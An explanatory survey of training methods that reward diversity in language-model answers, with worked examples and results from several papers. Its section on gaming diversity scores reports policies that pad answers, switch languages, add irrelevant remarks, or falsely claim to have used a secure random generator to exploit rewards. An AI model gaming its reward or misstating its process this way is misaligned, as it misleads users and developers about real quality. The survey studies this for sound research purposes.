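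The user decides how to measure how unusual an answer is. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the answer's improbability under the model, the rarity of its words, and a language model's judgment. Improbability is risky for long answers because an odd phrasing of a common idea is also improbable. It suits short fields with few possible phrasings, such as those in their first experiment. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, birthplace and job, and the original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. When the researchers sampled new answers throughout training, DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diverse attributes than DPO, with better quality. In a story-writing task, diversity rose by 74.6% at a similar win rate.

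DivPO did less well in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as with GRPO, but its win rate was 43.5%, about five points below GRPO's. The two methods use different training algorithms, so DivPO's rule for choosing pairs may not explain the whole gap.

### Bonuses for rare final answers

For mathematics problems, final answers already partition the outputs. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that even large samples from its starting models contained, on average, fewer than 50 different final answers per question, few enough to count. Counting them takes almost no compute compared with running a semantic classifier.

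Song and colleagues' historical bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times training has already produced the answer to that question. A new answer earns at most 1, and one that has appeared 100 times earns 0.1. The bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. They suspect that it encouraged the policy to revisit wrong answers that the checker had already rejected. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixed much of this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one afterwards.

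A second version penalises repetition within the current batch. In the batch of four, each Lisbon answer would lose 0.25 and the other two would lose nothing. The two versions encourage different kinds of variety. A policy could maximise the historical bonus by filling a batch with copies of one rare answer, and it could satisfy the batch penalty by giving the same few distinct answers in every batch.

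The table compares both with GRPO, which includes a KL penalty, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model partway through training. The last two columns show the number of different answers in a batch of eight.

| Training | Token entropy | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.095 | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Historical bonus with constant | 0.100 | 2.27 | 4.86 |
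| Batch penalty | 0.125 | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The batch penalty increased variety only on questions that the policy had not solved. All correct solutions to a question have the same final answer and fall into the same class, so neither version rewards a policy for keeping two methods of proof. More varied guesses on hard problems can still raise pass@k, and both versions improved it in most settings.

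Song and colleagues also found that a loss of diversity on some prompts spreads to others. When GRPO narrowed a model's answers to questions it could solve, the model gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the original model did, even though those questions supplied no reward signal. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that grouping reasoning by final answer speeds up learning only if an update to one chain of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer.

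### Novelty in hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, do without explicit classes. Their method, RepExp, represents each answer by a vector h, the average of the model's last-layer internal activations over the answer's tokens. The bonus is hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where

Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant, and the sum on the right runs over the answers in the batch. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other answers share. Suppose λ is 1, the vectors have length 1, the two Lisbon vectors are identical, and all other pairs are perpendicular. Each Lisbon answer gets a bonus of 1/3, while Porto and Cusco each get 1/2. RepExp adds the bonus to the correctness reward, so Cusco gets the same novelty bonus as Porto.

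On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RepExp reached the same accuracy in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. On other mathematics problems, its answers were less probable under the original model than GRPO's, so training had not simply made familiar answers more common. But RepExp was slightly worse than GRPO-Unlikeliness on AIME for fewer than 64 attempts. Tuyls and colleagues also did not count solution methods. RepExp needs no separate classifier or embedding model, which keeps the added computation low.

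The same paper used the bonus to select a varied subset from thousands of finished answers. A checker then had to examine fewer answers before finding a correct one, especially for strong models and hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse. Selection also failed when the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, probably because the method scored incoherent answers as novel. Selection worked far better on proteins, where the average number of candidates examined before finding a plausible one fell from 240.3 to 6.7. Plausibility was estimated with a prediction program, and laboratory tests might give a different figure.

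### A numbered strategy for each answer

Another approach gives the policy a number to condition on and rewards it for answering differently under different numbers. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, add a prefix such as "Strategy 3" to each prompt. If s is the strategy number and Y the answer, training maximises their mutual information for each prompt,

I(Y; s) = H(Y) − H(Y|s).

This is high when answers vary across strategies and stay consistent within each one. To get k answers, the user asks for one from each of k strategies.

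Shah and colleagues apply this objective to tokens, so it shares a weakness with the ordinary entropy bonus. An answer determines its meaning class Z, and therefore

I(Y; s) = I(Z; s) + I(Y; s|Z).

The last term is information about the strategy that comes from wording alone. If strategy 1 always produces "Go to Lisbon" and strategy 2 always produces "Try visiting Lisbon", the mutual information is ln 2, the same as if strategy 2 always produced "Go to Kyoto". The practical reward can exceed the true mutual information because it compares each token's probability under the chosen strategy with an unweighted average over all strategies, even after earlier tokens have revealed which strategy is in use. A consistent difference in style can therefore earn a reward again at every token.

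Shah and colleagues prove that the improvement in pass@k lies between two increasing functions of the mutual information. One of their assumptions is that strategies with different output distributions also have different chances of success. Two phrasings of the same solution break this assumption, so the theorem can't rule out superficial strategies.

On school mathematics problems, UpSkill raised pass@k by an average of about 3% for a Qwen and a Llama model without reducing pass@1. The third model tested, a smaller one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, got worse. The method adds computation because the policy must score every answer under each strategy to calculate the average.

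### Scoring sets of answers

A polychromic objective scores a set of answers as a whole. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), the score is the set's average reward multiplied by a measure of its diversity. Every answer in the set gets the same advantage, which depends on how the set's score compares with the scores of other sets from the same starting point.

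Suppose diversity is the number of different cities divided by the number of answers, and the score is average reward times diversity. The set with Lisbon twice, Porto and Cusco has an average reward of 0.75 and a diversity of 0.75, for a score of 0.56. If this is higher than the average set's score, training makes all four answers more likely, including the incorrect one, Cusco. The score can also rise when accuracy falls. Four correct recommendations of Lisbon score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and replacing one with Cusco gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

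Hamid and colleagues intend the shared advantage to protect unusual behaviour that hasn't yet succeeded. They argue that entropy bonuses mostly produce local variation between tokens and that the reward can easily outweigh them. They tested the method on small grid worlds and a set of algorithmic creativity tasks. A version of PPO with the polychromic objective had higher success rates and pass@k, and was more robust to changes in the starting position.

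To compare sets, the method generates eight continuations from each of several selected states and forms sets of four. This requires extra sampling and an environment that can return to an earlier state. Returning is easy for text, where a saved prefix is enough, but may be impossible for an agent that has already sent an email.

### Gaming the diversity score

Li and colleagues tested a crude diversity measure by replacing their classifier with the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. In open-ended chat, quality was about as high as with DARLING, but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%. The policy had learned to switch languages or add irrelevant remarks after its final answer, such as reflections on how hard the problem was.

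A semantic classifier is harder to game, but some of DARLING's outputs raise doubts. One user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and said no reasoning was needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version gave Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but a shopper who wanted only a name would see the same answer twice. When asked to pick a number, the trained model gave 53 in two of four attempts and added a claim that it had used a secure random number generator. Such padding could lead the classifier to count a repeated choice as a new answer, though a few examples can't show that the diversity reward caused the padding.

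*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of failure. In its experiments, copies of a language model talked to one another without a topic, usually three at a time, for 200 to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but embeddings of the text showed that each conversation settled close to where it had begun. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range of content. The collapse happened without any further training, so it differs from the narrowing that rewards cause.

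Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including new prompts, mixtures of models, and reinforcement learning that directly rewarded diversity. None reliably restored varied, coherent conversation. Only training for diversity significantly increased the distance between the embeddings of separate conversations. It made the conversations degenerate into repetitive, often nonsensical text, and their embeddings were far apart because each conversation repeated something different.

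Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 had the opposite effect on the same measure. In one model, the distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, while the cumulative vocabulary grew about 36-fold. Embedding distance can be high or low for text with no useful meaning, so a reward based on it needs a separate test of coherence.

The usual safeguard is quality gating, which rewards novelty only in answers that pass a quality test. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives each correct answer a bonus of 1 minus its highest embedding similarity to any other answer in the group or any earlier answer to the same prompt. Wrong answers get no bonus. When every answer in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO has no reward signal, but this bonus still favours less familiar solutions. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the bonus raised average pass@1 over six benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%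 and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%.

DARLING's multiplication and DivPO's threshold are both softer gates. A gate does not stop a policy from padding correct solutions until they look different. It also doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails, which is where Song et al. and Hamid et al. most want exploration. Rewarding rare wrong answers can be worthwhile on those problems, because one of them may lead to a correct method.

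Gating also depends on a quality measure that the policy can't exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model against a language-model judge with a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose steadily, but the win rate under a separate judge did not consistently improve. They got better results by comparing stories in pairs and adding new criteria during training. People preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Changing the diversity rule during training might make it harder to exploit too, but they tested changes only to the quality criteria.

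### Who should choose the partition

A semantic bonus protects only the distinctions in its partition. In the earlier example, an assistant recommends 500 destinations, 50 of them owned by one firm. Suppose the firm's destinations have a quality of 1.00 and all others 0.97, perhaps because the reward model has a slight bias. Under DARLING's reward with large batches, all the recommendations can then go to the firm's destinations. When those 50 share the recommendations equally, each still earns 1.00 × 0.98 = 0.98, while any other destination could earn at most 0.97.

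Now suppose that ten firms own 50 destinations each and that the partition groups answers by owner. The favoured firm's share then settles at about 12%, close to the 10% it had before training. But this partition doesn't reward the assistant for recommending more than one destination per firm. Combining the owner and destination labels doesn't help, because each destination has only one owner, so the result is the original partition by destination. The developer needs a separate bonus for each kind of variety.

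In practice, whoever supplies the labels often makes the choice. DARLING's classifier for chat was trained on NoveltyBench's human annotations and agreed with them on 78% of 100 test pairs. The classifier for mathematics was trained on another language model's labels for whether two solutions used different strategies. It agreed with that model on 89% of 200 test pairs, which is weak evidence of whether a mathematician would agree. Li and colleagues also considered using a language model as the judge throughout training, but it would have cost too much, and the models they tried matched human judgements of chat answers less well than the small classifier did.

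Users can best judge which differences matter for an ordinary request. The shopper can say whether two reasons for buying from Bellroy count as two suggestions, and a mathematician can say whether two proofs share a method. But users can't be expected to list every attribute that a policy might exploit for a side objective, and developers may share the assumptions that let that objective into the reward. An outside auditor could reserve some partitions, such as ownership, for testing only. Once a partition is in the reward, a good score on it is weaker evidence of real variety, because the policy may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.
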